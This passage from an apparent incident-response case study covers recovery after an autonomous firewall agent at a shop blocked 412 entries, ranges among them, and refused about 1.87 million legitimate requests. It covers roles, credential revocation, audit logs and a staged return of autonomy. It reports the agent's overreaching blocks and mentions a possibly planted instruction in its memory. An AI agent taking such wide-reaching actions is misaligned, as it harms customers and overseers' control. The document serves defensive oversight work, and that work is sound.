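Blocked customers cannot read a notice on the shop's website, so another company has to host the status page outside the shop's firewall. The communications lead should also use email and social media. The first notice can go out at 14:10 and say that the firewall is refusing some customers by mistake, that the shop is removing the blocks, and when the next update will come. It should not deny that the shop is under attack. Support staff can tell callers that a failed connection is not in itself a sign that someone has entered their account. The shop should phone its partners, because email from those affected may not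 get through.

| Role | First half hour | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On-call analyst | Puts the agent into read-only mode and watches the real attack | Approves blocks by hand |
| Incident commander | Decides the order of removal and records the time of each step | Declares the end of the incident |
| Network engineer | Copies and edits the production list | Repairs the other lists and the pipeline |
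| Second engineer | Checks each edit and tests from outside | Repairs the agent's memory |
| Communications lead | Informs customers and partners | Publishes an explanation |
| Head of network security | Decides whether to use the kill switch | Decides whether the agent may restart |

A small company can combine some of these roles, but someone other than the person who edits the list should also check it. The second engineer also tries the test entry, because Saul wants every revocation confirmed.

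The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says the record of each tool call should show whether a person approved it. Where full prompts are too sensitive to store, the centre suggests keeping a redacted version, or a hash together with details such as the time and user. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Investigators can use it to confirm that a text they already have is the one the agent received, but they cannot recover an unknown text from it. Redacted prompts are more useful for this agent because a hash could not show investigators that an attacker had planted an instruction.

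The team should disable the agent's identity rather than delete it. Microsoft says that deleting a blueprint also deletes the identities of the agents under it, and that the deletion becomes permanent after 30 days. An investigation can easily last longer than that. In Microsoft's audit logs, creating an agent identity looks the same as creating an ordinary program's account, so investigators have to check a separate field to find the agents.

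### Restarting the agent with less autonomy

The agent can stay in read-only mode for as long as the shop needs. Before it may write to any list again, the team should be able to confirm that:

- all three deny lists and the pipeline's copy are correct
- no old credential will start working again
- the firewall program stops all 40 wrong requests in a replay
- engineers have repaired the agent's memory
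- the head of network security has accepted the remaining risk in writing

Restoring the agent's access can also make its old credentials usable again, which is easy to overlook. On Google Cloud, if the analyst disabled the service account at 14:05 and someone enables it again at 14:40, a token from 14:00 may still have 20 minutes left. Google Cloud says to wait at least 60 minutes before enabling the account again, or longer if the operator has extended the life of its tokens. On AWS, the team should revoke the old sessions before it lifts the denial on the role, since an unexpired session could otherwise write again. AWS does not state that order explicitly, but it follows from how the two controls work.

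The replay has to include the 372 good requests as well as the wrong ones, because otherwise a rule that refused every request would pass. Suppose the new rule refuses any request to block a range, and holds any request to block an address from which more than five customers logged in during the past day. It stops the requests for the nine ranges and for 26 of the 31 single addresses. It lets the other five requests through because those addresses belong to partners whose programs never log in as customers. The engineers add the partners to the never-block list and run the replay again.

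Wazuh's *Incident response (IR)* describes a commercial example of lower autonomy. Mobius, the company's system for sorting security alerts, can block IP addresses only after someone enables blocking for a particular environment, and by default an analyst approves each block. In automatic mode, the system still holds some cases for approval, including attacks it inferred from a pattern across many alerts. Each block affects only the machine that was attacked. The never-block list applies in both modes, and Wazuh tells users to fill it in before they turn on automatic blocking.

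These settings would have prevented part of the shop's outage. A block on one machine cannot spread to three environments, and the agent's wide ranges look like the kind of inference that Mobius would hold. Mobius's limit of one action per address per hour would not have helped, because the agent blocked 412 different entries once each. The shop would also have to change the default that lets Mobius block internal addresses without approval in automatic mode. That default is meant to stop an intruder who is moving from machine to machine, but an agent that had misjudged the company's own systems could do serious damage with it.

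The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises re-enabling features gradually and with stronger controls. The shop might let the agent write to the testing list for a week, then let it propose blocking single addresses in production, with an analyst approving each block. If the approved blocks cause no trouble for a month, the agent could block single addresses by itself for 15 minutes at a time. Blocking a range would always need a person's approval.

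An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each entry would need almost three and a half hours to review all 412. During another large attack, the shop would have to depend on its fixed rules and an extra login check until the agent regains some autonomy.

### The review

A week later, the team adds up the damage. If wrong refusals rose steadily until 14:06 and the removal of the ranges took full effect at 14:14, the firewall refused about 1.87 million legitimate requests:

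| Period | Legitimate requests refused | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00–14:06, while the agent was adding entries | 432,000 | 23% |
| 14:06–14:14, until the ranges were gone | 1,152,000 | 62% |
| 14:14–14:30, until the single addresses were gone | 288,000 | 15% |

Most of the harm came after the agent had stopped. A faster alert would have helped, but the shop can gain more by preparing the script that finds the ranges and practising the edit. Each minute saved on those steps would have prevented 126,000 refused customer requests.

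The review also has to examine the analyst's decision to lift the limits. Raising the usual cap of 20 blocks in ten minutes was reasonable, because under it the agent could not have kept up with an attack from 372 addresses. Most of the harm came from also letting the agent block ranges. If the shop had kept the ban on ranges, the agent could still have blocked all 372 attackers, and wrong refusals would have peaked at 300 a second instead of 2,400. An analyst may therefore raise the cap without a second person, but lifting the ban on ranges now requires one, who must first see how many customers logged in from each range during the past day.
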